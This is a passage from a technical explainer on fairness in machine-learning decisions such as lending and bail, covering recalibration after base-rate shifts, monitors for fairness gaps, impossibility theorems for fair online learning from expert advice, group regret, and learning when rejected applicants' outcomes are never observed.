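When group B's base rate rises from 30% to 50%, the odds of repaying at each old score are multiplied by 1/(0.3/0.7) = 2.33. People who used to score 0.4 now have a 61% chance of repaying. The bank keeps its threshold at 0.5, so it starts to accept them, and group B's false negative rate falls from 40% to 26.7%.

If the base rate had instead fallen from 30% to 20%, people with a score of 0.6 would have only a 47% chance of repaying. The bank would start to reject them, and group B's false negative rate would rise from 40% to 70%. Group A's would still be 20%, so an accurate correction would widen the gap from 20 points to 50. Retraining on new data can have the same effect, because it also adjusts the classifier to the new base rate.

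Changing thresholds to satisfy another fairness criterion also removes the protection. When Asiaee and Aryan reset thresholds to restore demographic parity after a simulated shift, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.106 to 0.020, but the equalized odds gap rose from 0.029 to about 0.15. They define the equalized odds gap as the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the increase came from false negatives.

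Davis and colleagues also tested recalibrating their models whenever calibration deteriorated. The readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3% during the study, and recalibration reduced the readmission model's sensitivity to below its original level, much as in the bank's second case. For readmission, recalibration also returned the gaps between women and men in accuracy and specificity to near their starting size. It partly reduced the growth of these gaps for mortality and had no clear effect on them for pneumonia. The researchers chose when and how to update the models based on the whole patient population, only about 9% of whom were women.

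Recalibrating each group separately isn't a reliable fix either. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, simulated 16 diseases in three patient cohorts each and recalibrated the scores within each insurance group. The equalized odds gap shrank in 19 of the 48 runs and grew in 28. It shrank in all 48 when they chose thresholds specifically to reduce it. A bank that wants equal false negative rates should therefore check them after every update, even one that makes its scores more accurate.

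### Detecting a gap in deployment

A monitor that recalculates the gap every month has many chances to be wrong. Suppose each month's 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true gap. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss in five years is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Cano and colleagues distinguish a monitor that has a 95% chance of being right at each check from one that has a 95% chance of being right at all of them. The second needs wider intervals. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) developed monitors for equal opportunity whose margin of error shrinks as decisions accumulate, and demonstrated them on a simulated bank. More data helps less if the classifier keeps changing, because older decisions came from classifiers that the bank no longer uses.

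A sequential test lets an auditor stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, designed one for an auditor who can see only a model's decisions and must determine whether a gap exceeds 5 percentage points. After each case, the auditor finds the pair of true positive rates that best fits the data among those with a gap above 5 points, and the best-fitting pair among those with a smaller gap. The test statistic is

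Λ = log(likelihood of the best pair above the limit / likelihood of the best pair within it).

The auditor reports a violation if Λ reaches 2.77, reports compliance if it falls to −1.56, and otherwise examines another case, up to 4,000 cases in total. Pitsiorlas and colleagues ran the test 20 times on each of four models that predict whether people earn more than $50,000, comparing women and men.

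| Data and model | Actual gap | Reported compliance | Reported violation | Inconclusive | Average cases examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, less trained | 0.9 points | 90% | 10% | 0% | 1,257 |
| California, well trained | 2.0 points | 70% | 0% | 30% | 2,711 |
| Older census data, well trained | 7.5 points | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2,751 |
| Older census data, less trained | 8.2 points | 0% | 30% | 70% | 2,492 |

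The test rarely gave a wrong answer, but it usually failed to detect gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points. Pitsiorlas and colleagues attribute these misses to the small number of truly positive people, only 3,362 in the older census data. The size of the gaps probably mattered too. The same two models had demographic parity gaps of about 17 points, far above the limit, and the test detected those every time, after an average of about 200 cases.

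An auditor of a live system would also need far more people than the table suggests, because the researchers supplied only cases known to be truly positive. A lender can't count its false negatives directly, because it never sees whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

Even when outcomes do become known, it can take years. Baumeister and colleagues replayed the COMPAS records from Broward County as if they were arriving live, with a monitor that raised an alarm when error rates differed between groups by more than 10 percentage points. People count as not having re-offended only after two years without a new offence, so the monitor could not measure false positive rates before then. Within a month of the first results, it detected the racial gap in false positive rates that ProPublica had reported. Baumeister and colleagues consider the two-year wait a minor drawback for a tool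 that courts use for a long time. The wait is a serious drawback for a model that its developer updates every year, because each result would describe a version no longer in use.

Their monitor avoids early false alarms by starting from the assumption that the groups are alike. It estimates each rate as

(cases with the outcome + 50) / (all relevant cases + 100),

as if it had already seen 100 people in each group and half of them had the outcome. If a bank accepts 9 of the first 10 repayers in group A and 5 of the first 10 in group B, the raw gap is 40 points but the estimate is only 3.6. The price is slower detection in small groups. After 100 repayers from each group, true positive rates of 80% and 60% would appear as 65% and 55%, so a gap of 20 points would look like 10. The monitor also counts every case since it started, so it tracks cumulative parity and would be slow to notice a recent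 change.

Roy and colleagues tested a method that responds to recent changes. It calculates the equalized odds gap S in each new batch of 1,200 patients and keeps a running total called a CUSUM (cumulative sum):

new total = max(0, old total + S − usual gap − 0.005).

The usual gap is the average over eight initial batches. Small fluctuations tend to cancel out, while a lasting increase raises the total until it triggers an alarm. If the usual gap is 0.20, the alarm level is 0.31 and the gap rises to 0.30, the total grows by 0.095 per batch. The alarm then sounds after the fourth batch, by which time the model has assessed 4,800 patients.

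In each of the 48 simulated runs, Roy and colleagues made the model miss more sick patients among those who were uninsured or on Medicaid. They set the alarm level at a multiple of the usual variation in the gap.

| Alarm level | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | about 1,800 patients | 59 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 3,000 patients | 27 |
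| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | about 3,400 patients | 11 |

At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three simulated cohorts, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. An alarm level that works well in one hospital may therefore fail in another, so Roy and colleagues recommend setting it with data from the population where the model will be used. Their monitor also uses the initial gap as its baseline, so it would not detect unfairness that was present from the start and stayed the same.

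## Why accurate online learning can break equal false negative rates

A bank can keep learning without building a new classifier by watching how several existing rules perform and learning which to trust. Blum and colleagues proved that this can produce unequal false negative rates even if each rule has the same rate in group A as in group B. For some sequences of applicants, any learner that performs about as well as its best rule ends up with unequal cumulative rates, meaning rates over the whole history of decisions.

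### Learning from expert advice

The proof uses a standard model, prediction with expert advice. An expert is any source of predictions, such as a classifier, a loan officer or a rule that rejects everyone. Each round has three steps:

1. An applicant arrives, and every expert predicts whether this person would repay.
2. The learner gives each expert a probability, based on earlier rounds, and follows one expert drawn at random with those probabilities.
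3. The learner finds out whether the person would repay, and so which experts were right.

A real bank never finds out whether the people it rejects would have repaid. But a learner with less information can't do better, so anything impossible in this setting is impossible for the bank too.

An expert's loss in a round is 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. The learner's loss is its probability of being wrong. Over T rounds,

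regret = learner's total loss − total loss of the best single expert.

Nobody knows which expert is best until the end. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the outcomes are. Researchers formalize this guarantee by imagining an adversary who knows the learner's algorithm and chooses the outcomes to make it fail. An oblivious adversary fixes its plan in advance, while an adaptive one responds to what has happened so far.

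The best-known no-regret algorithm is multiplicative weights. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and the learner follows each expert with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the algorithm updates the weights:

new weight = old weight × (1 − η)^loss,

where η is a small number called the learning rate. Suppose η is 0.1 and there are two experts. After ten rounds, one has made two mistakes and the other five, so their weights are 0.81 and 0.59, and the learner follows the first with a probability of 58%. After 100 rounds with 20 and 50 mistakes, that probability is 96%.

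With d experts, the learner's expected total loss is at most

(1 + η) × (best expert's loss) + ln(d)/η.

With two experts and 10,000 rounds, a learning rate of 0.0083 keeps regret below 167 mistakes, or 1.7% of rounds. With a million rounds and a suitable learning rate, regret stays below 0.17% of rounds.

Blum and colleagues use ε-approximate regret, a slightly weaker requirement than the usual no-regret standard. It compares the learner's loss with (1 + ε) times each expert's loss. If ε is 0.01, the learner may make 1% more mistakes than the best expert. A learner that meets the no-regret standard also meets this one, so an impossibility result for approximate regret applies to no-regret learners too.

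### Two fair experts, one unequal record

The first theorem concerns learners that ignore group membership, and it needs only two experts. The rejecting expert rejects everyone, so its false negative rate is 100% in both groups. The imperfect expert is wrong slightly more than a quarter of the time, whatever the applicant's group or true outcome, so its false negative rate is just over 25% in both groups. Each expert's false positive rate is also the same in both groups.

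Applicants arrive at random from the two groups, which are equally large. With 800 applicants, the expected numbers are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B | Mistakes by rejecting expert | Mistakes by imperfect expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 400 | 100 repay, 100 default | 200 default | 100 | just over 100 |
| Last 400 | 100 repay, 100 default | 200 repay | 300 | just over 100 |
| All 800 | 200 repay, 200 default | 200 repay, 200 default | 400 | just over 200 |

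Overall, the groups are the same size and have the same base rate. Only the order differs.

In the first half, the rejecting expert makes slightly fewer mistakes than the imperfect expert. If the learner relied on the imperfect expert for a sizeable share of these rounds, the adversary could make everyone in the second half default. The rejecting expert would then make no further mistakes, so the learner could never make up for its extra mistakes in the first half. A no-regret learner therefore has to follow the rejecting expert almost all the time in the first half.

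By the halfway point, the learner has made about 100 mistakes. The imperfect expert will finish with just over 200, so the learner can make only about 100 more if it is to stay close to that total. The rejecting expert makes 300 mistakes in the second half, so the learner has to switch to the imperfect expert almost at once. As the number of applicants grows, the share of rounds it can take to switch shrinks toward zero, apart from an allowance that depends on the size of the lead.

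The false negative rates follow directly:

- In group A, the learner rejects all 100 repayers in the first half and 25 of the 100 in the second, which makes 125 of 200, or 5/8.
- In group B, all 200 repayers apply in the second half, and the learner rejects 50 of them, or 1/4.

The gap is 3/8, or 37.5 percentage points. Group A also has the higher false positive rate (12.5% versus 0%), because all of group B's defaulters apply while the learner is rejecting everyone.

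In the proof, the rejecting expert's lead is √ε. Group A's false negative rate is then at least 5/8 − √ε and group B's is at most 1/4 + 33√ε, so the gap is at least 3/8 − 34√ε. (The last line of the published proof has a plus sign, but the proof's bounds give a minus.) This bound is conservative. If the learner's ordinary regret vanishes and the lead is 1 percentage point, the learner can follow the rejecting expert in only about 2% of second-half rounds, and the gap is at least 36 percentage points.

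The adversary never has to carry out its threat to make everyone default, because a no-regret learner never triggers it. The same sequence therefore defeats every no-regret learner.

### What the conflict depends on

If the same 800 people applied in random order, the conflict would disappear. The rejecting expert would be wrong half the time from the start, and the imperfect expert a quarter of the time. The learner would soon settle on the imperfect expert, and both groups' false negative rates would approach 25%. More generally, when applicants are drawn independently from one distribution, the number of rounds a learner needs to identify the best expert grows only logarithmically with the number of experts. The learner can then follow that expert, whose false negative rates are equal across groups.

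Even then, the learner has to follow the same expert for everyone to keep false negative rates equal. Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, and the experts are a rule that accepts everyone and a rule that rejects everyone. A bank that learned separately for each group would accept all of group A and reject all of group B. Its false negative rates would be 0% for group A and 100% for group B, although each expert has the same rate in both groups.

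Real applicants don't arrive in random order, since recessions and earlier lending decisions affect who can repay. But the theorem's sequence is extreme, because at first everyone in group B defaults and later everyone repays. A gentler change produces a smaller gap. Suppose group B's base rate rises from 25% to 75% at the halfway point, group A's stays at 50%, and the imperfect expert is wrong slightly more than 37.5% of the time. By the same reasoning, the learner must switch experts halfway, and the gap is 15.6 percentage points.

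The conflict also depends on measuring fairness over the whole history. In every round, the learner gives creditworthy applicants from both groups the same chance of a loan, so it satisfies per-round parity. The cumulative gap arises because half of group A's repayers apply during the strict period and none of group B's do: (50% − 0%) × (100% − 25%) = 37.5 points. Whenever the experts' rates are equal in each round, a no-regret learner can satisfy per-round parity by ignoring group membership. The theorem therefore doesn't limit a bank that only wants to treat each month's applicants alike.

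The result also depends on the requirement of vanishing regret. If the bank had followed the imperfect expert throughout, it would have had equal false negative rates and no regret on this sequence, though it couldn't have known this at the halfway point. With a lead of 1 point, waiting would have caused only one extra mistake per 100 applicants in the first half, and the bank could have changed course if group B had kept defaulting. With a lead of 5 points, waiting would have meant five extra mistakes per 100, and a no-regret learner would still have had a gap of at least 31 points. The bank has to judge how much accuracy to risk to avoid such a gap, because the theorem doesn't settle that.

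### A learner that sees group membership

In the first half of the sequence above, a learner that knew each applicant's group could follow the imperfect expert for group A and the rejecting expert for group B. It would then make about 150 mistakes instead of 200, with a false negative rate of 25% in both groups. Blum and colleagues therefore needed a different construction, with an adaptive adversary, for their second theorem.

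One expert now accepts everyone and the other rejects everyone. Each applicant belongs to a minority group A with probability b < 0.49, and otherwise to group B.

In the first phase, which lasts about 1% of the rounds, everyone from group B defaults. When someone from group A applies, the adversary looks at the learner's probability of rejecting this person. The person would default if that probability is below about 99% and repay otherwise.

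The learner must sometimes reject members of group A with a probability of at least 99%. If it always kept that probability lower, everyone from group A would default, and the learner would have at least a 1% chance of being wrong about each of them. The adversary could then add a second phase in which everyone defaults, and the learner would have measurable regret compared with the rejecting expert. Creditworthy members of group A apply only when the probability of rejection is at least 99%, so the group's false negative rate is about 99%.

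In the second phase, everyone from group B repays and everyone from group A defaults. The accepting expert is now wrong only about group A. To keep up with it, the learner has to accept enough people from group B to bring that group's false negative rate down to about 0.5/(1 − b) or less. The gap is therefore at least

0.99 − 0.5/(1 − b) = (0.49 − 0.99b)/(1 − b).

When the minority makes up 20% of applicants, the minimum gap is 0.365. This bound is conservative as well, because the proof replaces the accepting expert's error rate on the second phase, b, with its upper limit of 0.49. Keeping b gives a larger minimum gap, (0.98 − 1.99b)/(1 − b).

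| Minority share b | Gap in the published theorem | Gap if the proof keeps b |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.4 points | 86.8 points |
| 20% | 36.5 points | 72.8 points |
| 40% | 15.7 points | 30.7 points |

These gaps are large, but they can affect very few people. With a million applicants and a minority share of 20%, group A has about 200,000 members. The construction guarantees only about 20 creditworthy people among them and allows at most about 2,000, while almost everyone in group B is creditworthy. The adversary also has to base whether a person would repay on how the learner is about to treat them. That kind of dependence is much harder to find in real lending than a change in the economy. The second theorem shows that knowing people's groups does not always prevent the conflict, but it is weak evidence that a lender would encounter it.

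Blum and colleagues note that their construction can't be extended to groups of equal size with equal numbers of positive and negative outcomes. They leave open whether a learner that uses group membership could keep false negative rates equal in some such cases, and no later work seems to have answered this.

In *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability*, Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz (2021) give a general method for settings where people's groups and features arrive at random but an adversary chooses the outcomes. They prove that a learner can meet an accuracy goal and a fairness constraint together if and only if, for every fixed random strategy the adversary might use, the learner has a reply whose long-run averages satisfy both.

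Their theorem applies when the acceptable averages form a convex set, which means that mixing two acceptable records always gives another acceptable one. Equal average loss has this property, and Chzhen and colleagues' conclusions about it are similar to those of Blum and colleagues. Equal false negative rates don't have this property, because two records that each have equal rates can have unequal rates when combined, as in the earlier example of a strict month and a lenient one. The method therefore doesn't directly answer the open question.

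### Equal error rates survive, if the learner isn't too good

Equal overall error rates, which count false positives and false negatives together, are easier to preserve. Blum and colleagues prove that if every expert has the same error rate in each group, a learner can keep its own rates equal by running a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each group. This works even if an adversary chooses the order in which the groups arrive.

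The proof follows the sum of the experts' weights within one group. Let L* be the number of mistakes the best expert makes there. At the end, its weight is (1 − η)^L*. No expert has a greater weight, so the sum lies between this number and d times this number. The sum also shrinks in each round by a factor of roughly 1 − η × (learner's loss). The learner's total loss therefore determines how far the sum falls, and the best expert's loss limits that fall in both directions. For a learning rate below 1/2, the result is

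(1 − 4η) × L* ≤ learner's loss ≤ (1 + η) × L* + ln(d)/η.

The right-hand side is the usual guarantee that the learner does almost as well as the best expert, and the left-hand side shows that it does hardly any better. Since each expert has equal error rates in groups A and B, the same expert is best for both. Each copy of the algorithm ends up with an error rate close to that expert's, so the two copies' error rates are close to each other.

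With two experts and a learning rate of 0.01, the gap in error rates is at most 6 percentage points once about 7,000 people from each group have applied. If the experts' error rates differ between groups by up to 2 percentage points, the limit rises to 8.

To choose the learning rates for the tightest guarantee, the bank needs to know in advance roughly how many people will apply from each group. Guzmán, Mehta and Mortazavi (2021), in *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning*, removed this requirement by using a learning rate that falls over time. For this version of the algorithm they proved that

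−½ × √(T ln d) ≤ regret ≤ √(T ln d).

The gap between groups is then at most 1.5 × √(ln d / T₀), where T₀ is the number of people in the smallest group. With two experts and 10,000 people in that group, this is 1.25 percentage points. Guzmán and colleagues also extend the result to equality at every point in the history. The experts must then have equal error rates at every point too, which rules out an expert that makes all its mistakes about one group early on and all its mistakes about the other later. They accept that this requirement may be impossible to satisfy exactly, and leave the details of an approximate version to later work.

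Running separate copies is essential. Blum and colleagues show how a single copy for everyone can fail, using an example with four stages of equal length. In each stage, one of the two experts is always right and the other is always wrong.

| Stage | Group that applies | Expert that is right | Expert the learner mostly trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | First | First |
| 2 | B | Second | First |
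| 3 | A | Second | Second |
| 4 | B | First | Second |

The first expert builds a lead in stage 1, and the second needs all of stage 2 to catch up. The same happens in reverse in stages 3 and 4. Each expert is right about half of each group, but the learner is right about nearly everyone in group A and wrong about nearly everyone in group B.

The left-hand side of the inequality matters just as much, and some more advanced algorithms don't satisfy it. Learners with low shifting regret do nearly as well as the best sequence of experts that changes only a few times, so they adapt quickly when a different expert becomes the best one. Suppose group A applies first, and the adversary always makes whichever expert the learner is more likely to follow wrong and the other one right. The learner is then wrong at least half the time. Group B applies next. At first only one expert is wrong, and later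 only the other is. Each makes as many mistakes as it did on group A.

A learner that adapts quickly has an error rate of at least 50% in group A but close to 0% in group B, where it follows the right expert and switches once. Multiplicative weights adapts too slowly to benefit from switching. If each expert made half of the mistakes, it would still follow the wrong one throughout the second part of group B's applications, so its error rate in group B would also be close to 50%. This slowness keeps the two groups' error rates about equal, but it causes many avoidable mistakes about group B.

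According to Guzmán and colleagues, a broad family of algorithms also cannot do much better than the best expert. However, they found that a common shortcut for making such algorithms faster can remove this limit. In their example, the faster version beats the best fixed prediction by a margin that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Equalising both error rates under random arrivals

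Separate copies don't control how each group's mistakes divide into false negatives and false positives. In *Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online*, Sun, Ramirez and colleagues (2019) point out that the copies could produce a false positive rate of 100% in one group and 0% in another. Their alternative, G-FORCE, keeps separate weights for each combination of group and true outcome. The learner doesn't know the outcome when it makes a prediction, so it chooses at random between the group's weights for positive and negative outcomes. It calculates the probabilities for this choice from past data to try to cancel out the differences in error rates.

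Sun and colleagues tested it on simulated applicants who arrived at random. Group A made up 90% of them and had a base rate of 70%. The four experts were very unfair. Each was always right about one combination of group and outcome, and right half the time about the other three. The table shows the average gap in false negative rates.

| Group B's base rate | One set of weights for everyone | Separate weights for each group | G-FORCE |
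|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.3 points | 50.9 points | 30.4 points |
| 30% | 49.0 points | 48.6 points | 19.4 points |
| 50% | 48.8 points | 29.6 points | 11.1 points |
| 60% | 49.5 points | 2.2 points | 4.6 points |

G-FORCE reduced the gap most when the base rates were moderately different, and did slightly worse than separate weights when the base rates were close. In census data on income, the gap was 17 points with separate weights and 8 with G-FORCE. The reductions were only 2 to 3 points for COMPAS and German credit data, where the researchers considered the samples too small for firm conclusions.

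The improvement came with a small increase in regret, and the theory doesn't guarantee that regret vanishes. The upper limit on regret includes the added loss from using the weights for the wrong outcome, which can keep growing with the number of applicants. G-FORCE is designed to choose probabilities that cancel this added loss, but suitable ones may not exist.

### Near-best accuracy for every group

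Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, question whether parity is the right goal in the first place. If doctors have too little data to diagnose a minority well, they could equalise error rates by deliberately treating the majority worse, which would be absurd. Blum and Lykouris instead want a learner to predict as well as possible for each group. They measure this by group regret:

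group regret = learner's loss on the group's members − loss of the best expert for that group.

If nobody belongs to two groups, a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each group is enough. But a woman over 60 belongs to both the group of women and the group of people over 60, and the best experts for these groups may make different predictions about her. The sleeping experts method solves this problem by making a copy of each expert for each group, which is "awake" only when a member of that group applies. The learner chooses among the awake copies, and its regret compared with each copy counts only the rounds when that copy was awake.

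For a group with T(g) members and N copies in total, group regret grows no faster than √(T(g) × ln N), up to a constant, so the average regret per member approaches zero as the group grows. In the long run, no group could gain much by leaving the bank and setting up its own lender that follows the best expert for that group.

This guarantee doesn't equalise false negative rates. The bank's most accurate rule, which applies a threshold of 0.5 to the five-value score, has no group regret compared with any other rule based on that score. Yet it wrongly rejects 20% of repayers in group A and 40% in group B.

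The guarantee also doesn't extend to every measure of accuracy. Blum and Lykouris show that a learner can't always do nearly as well as each group's best expert on the average of the group's false negative and false positive rates. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people and share 20 members, 10 of whom would repay. The other 80 people in group A would all repay, and the other 80 in group B would all default.

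An expert that rejects the shared members and accepts everyone else in group A wrongly rejects 10 of that group's 90 repayers and accepts none of its 10 defaulters, so its average is 5.6%. An expert that accepts the shared members achieves the same average for group B. If nothing distinguishes the repayers among the shared members, the best compromise is to accept half of the shared members at random, which gives both groups an average of 27.8%. Opposite decisions are best for the two groups because each shared member who is wrongly accepted is one of only 10 defaulters in group A but one of 90 in group B. This conflict doesn't arise when all mistakes count equally, as they do in group regret.

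Blum and Lykouris's algorithm keeps a weight for every pair of expert and group, which is impossible if the experts are, say, all linear models. *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2023) makes the approach practical for larger problems by running one ordinary learner for each group and using sleeping experts only to choose between these learners. When predicting medical costs for overlapping groups defined by age, sex and smoking, this method had lower regret in every group than a single linear learner for everyone. For the age and sex groups, regret was negative, meaning the method predicted better than the best linear model for each group. But when regret is negative, the inequality behind Blum and colleagues' parity proof no longer holds.

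Some collections of groups are too large to list, such as all the groups defined by combinations of many personal attributes. Deng, Hsu and Liu (2024), in *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning*, use an optimisation procedure to search for the combination of group and rule on which the learner is doing worst, instead of checking every group. Earlier work had shown that no efficient algorithm can achieve low regret against every possible adversary, so their guarantees need an extra assumption. For example, they can assume either that chance partly determines who arrives or that the adversary reveals a set of future applicants' features before learning begins.

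All these methods require data on each person's group membership. Chzhen and colleagues show that without this information, low regret for every group may be impossible, unless people's other features reveal their group or the group makes no difference to the outcomes and losses.

The same algorithms are also useful when all the data are available from the start. A developer can run a sleeping-experts algorithm through a random sample of n people, then average the probabilities it used over all rounds to produce one predictor. For a group that makes up a share P of the population, the predictor's extra error compared with the group's best expert is roughly √(ln(number of experts × number of groups)/(nP)). *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which the square root disappears. For example, it disappears if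 nobody in the group has a chance of being positive close to 1/2 and one of the experts makes the best possible prediction for everyone in the group. With 10 experts, 20 groups and 10,000 people from the group in the sample, the extra error then falls from about 2.3 percentage points to 0.05, ignoring constants. The predictor achieves this improvement in every group that meets the conditions, and the developer doesn't need to know which groups those are.

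*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) presents another alternative to parity, a method that adjusts predictions after each outcome so that the average prediction in each group approaches the share of the group that is truly positive. In an experiment with COMPAS data, the method reduced the gap between the two. It keeps scores from staying too high or too low for a whole group, but when base rates differ it creates the same conflict with equal generalised error rates that Stewart and colleagues proved for base rate tracking.

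## Learning when rejected people's outcomes are never seen

A real bank finds out whether people would repay a loan only if it accepts them, unlike the learners in Blum and colleagues' theorems. Computer scientists call this partial feedback, and they call the resulting gap in the data the selective labels problem. Courts have the same problem, because they can't observe whether a defendant held in jail would have missed a court date if released.

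A false negative is a rejected person who would have repaid, so a bank with partial feedback never observes one. It can still calculate its positive predictive value, which depends only on accepted people. In the running example, the bank knows that 480 accepted people in group A and 180 in group B repaid, but not how many of the 440 rejected people in group A and 750 in group B would have. If none would have, the false negative rate is 0% in both groups. If all would have, it is 47.8% in group A and 80.6% in group B. Either group's rate could therefore be much higher than the other's. To calculate the rates, the bank would need each group's base rate, from which it could work out how many repayers it had rejected.

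The unseen group can be much larger than the seen one. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses Lending Club's data for 2012, when the company issued 53,367 loans with known outcomes and rejected 337,277 applications. Borrowers repaid 44,723 of the loans. If a tenth of the rejected applicants would have repaid, the company's false negative rate was 43%, and if half would have, it was 79%.

### Rates that look equal

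A lender that calculates its current rule's false negative rate among accepted people will get 0% for every group, because the rule rejected none of them. The equal opportunity gap measured this way is therefore always zero, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*.

Testing a new rule on past borrowers gives a more plausible answer, but it can still be wrong. Suppose the bank wants a stricter rule with equal false negative rates, and has outcomes only for the 810 people it accepted. In group A, it accepts only people who score 0.9. In group B, it accepts everyone who scores 0.9 and a random 80% of those who score 0.6.

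| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers who repaid | 480 | 180 |
| Of these, accepted by the new rule | 432 | 162 |
| Measured false negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| All applicants who would repay | 600 | 300 |
| True false negative rate | 28% | 46% |

The remaining 18-point gap is an example of what Kallus and Zhou (2018) call residual unfairness. It arises because the old rule had turned away 40% of the repayers in group B but only 20% of those in group A. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* proves that, under certain conditions, an adjustment based on accepted people leaves a gap that harms the same group the earlier decisions harmed. Kallus and Zhou also simulated 100,000 loan applicants. For every threshold they chose for the advantaged group, the matching threshold for the disadvantaged group was higher when calculated from approved loans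 than from everyone's outcomes.

Reweighting can sometimes correct this. If the bank used to accept one in four applicants of a certain type, each accepted person of that type counts as four. This works if the old decisions depended only on recorded features. It can't help with types of applicant that the bank always rejected, because the bank has no outcomes for them.

### Accepting everyone first

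Bechavod and colleagues asked how a lender could keep false negative rates nearly equal from the very first applicant while learning only from the people it accepts. In their setting, one applicant arrives in each round, drawn independently from a fixed population that is unknown to the lender. The lender must satisfy per-round parity to within a set limit. Their proofs concern false positive rates, and they state that analogous results hold for false negative rates. The version for false negative rates has three stages:

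1. The lender accepts the first T₀ applicants, where T₀ is roughly the square root of the total number of rounds T. Accepting everyone gives a false negative rate of 0% in both groups, so this stage is fair in any population. The lender also sees every outcome.
2. It uses these outcomes to estimate the gap that each candidate rule would produce. It keeps only the rules, and random mixtures of two rules, whose estimated gap is within the limit plus a margin for sampling error.
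3. For all later applicants, it runs a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of the surviving mixtures makes the fewest mistakes.

Mixing two rules is enough to get the highest accuracy that a limit on the gap permits. Suppose the limit is 5 points, one rule has an error rate of 20% and a gap of 10 points, and another has an error rate of 26% and no gap. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an error rate of 23% and a gap of at most 5 points. Two rules are enough because the most accurate permitted mixture lies on an edge of the polygon of error rates and gaps that Pinzón and colleagues described, and each edge joins two rules.

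A bandit algorithm requires its loss as input after each decision, but a lender can't tell whether a rejection was a mistake. Bechavod and colleagues solve this by changing the losses.

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 2 |
| Reject | 1 | 1 |

The lender always knows which loss applies, because the loss for a rejection is 1 whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The total loss under the table is the number of mistakes plus 1 for every defaulter, accepted or rejected. The added amount is the same for every rule, so the differences between rules don't change.

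The algorithm also gives every applicant at least a small chance of acceptance, so it keeps learning about people it would normally reject. If someone had a one-in-ten chance of acceptance and got the loan, their outcome counts ten times.

The assumption that applicants are drawn independently is important, because Blum and colleagues' impossibility results depend on an adversary who controls the sequence of applicants. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) lets an adversary choose the applicants, but it replaces equal group rates with individual fairness, monitored by a panel that reports violations.

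### How much regret buys how much fairness

A lender that must keep the gap within some limit can't expect to match the best rule that meets the same limit, because it is never quite certain which rules do. Bechavod and colleagues therefore compare the lender with the best rule whose gap is at most γ, but allow the lender's own gap to be as large as γ + β. They prove that regret of order √T is possible with a slack β of order T^(−1/4). A lender can also choose a smaller slack and accept more regret. For any α between 1/4 and 1/2, regret of order T^(2α) is possible with a slack of order T^(−α). With a million applicants, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a slack of 0.03 allows regret of about 1,000, while a slack of 0.01 raises it to about 10,000.

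| α | Slack | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3.2 points | 1,000 mistakes |
| 1/3 | 1 point | 10,000 mistakes |
| 0.4 | 0.4 points | 63,000 mistakes |
| 1/2 | 0.1 points | 1,000,000 mistakes |

Halving the slack quadruples the regret, because estimating a rate twice as precisely takes four times as many people. A lender could achieve the second row's result without a bandit algorithm by accepting everyone for about 10,000 rounds, then using whichever apparently fair rule did best on that data. The third stage of the algorithm is useful only to a lender that can tolerate a larger slack in exchange for fewer mistakes.

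No algorithm can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. The proof uses two populations that look almost identical and two lending rules. With a permitted gap of 3 points, one rule has an error rate of 19% and no gap in the first population, and the other has an error rate of 25% and a gap of 12 points. In the second population, these figures are swapped. A lender that doesn't know which population it faces can use each rule at most about a quarter of the time, because using the wrong one more often would push the gap above 3 points. For the other half of its decisions, it has to accept everyone or reject everyone, and is wrong 50% of the time. Telling the populations apart takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/(permitted gap)², and the lender makes many avoidable mistakes until then.

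This argument would work just as well if the lender saw every applicant's outcome. The lower bound therefore comes from uncertainty about which rules are fair, and partial feedback doesn't make regret grow any faster. But partial feedback does force the lender to make the bad loans in the early rounds, whereas with full feedback it could reject everyone while it learned.

Bechavod and colleagues describe the fairness constraint's effect on regret as mild. That is reasonable for how regret grows, but the constants in the proofs are too extreme to predict a real lender's losses. At a million rounds, one error term in the upper bound exceeds 35 mistakes per applicant, although the maximum possible is one. The lower bound covers less than one round unless the permitted gap is below about 0.18 points.

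### Accepting a few instead

If the bank in the example accepted 1,000 applicants without screening, half from each group, 550 would default. Its usual rule would accept 405 of the 1,000, of whom 75 would default. Accepting everyone would therefore add 475 bad loans and 120 good ones. Regret counts a bad loan and a missed good one equally, but for the lender that Hardt and colleagues considered, a bad loan costs 4.6 times as much.

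Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, object that a bank is unlikely to adopt a strategy that causes huge losses in some years. The objection is stronger outside lending. An employer with ten vacancies can't hire every applicant, and a court that released every defendant would be experimenting on the public.

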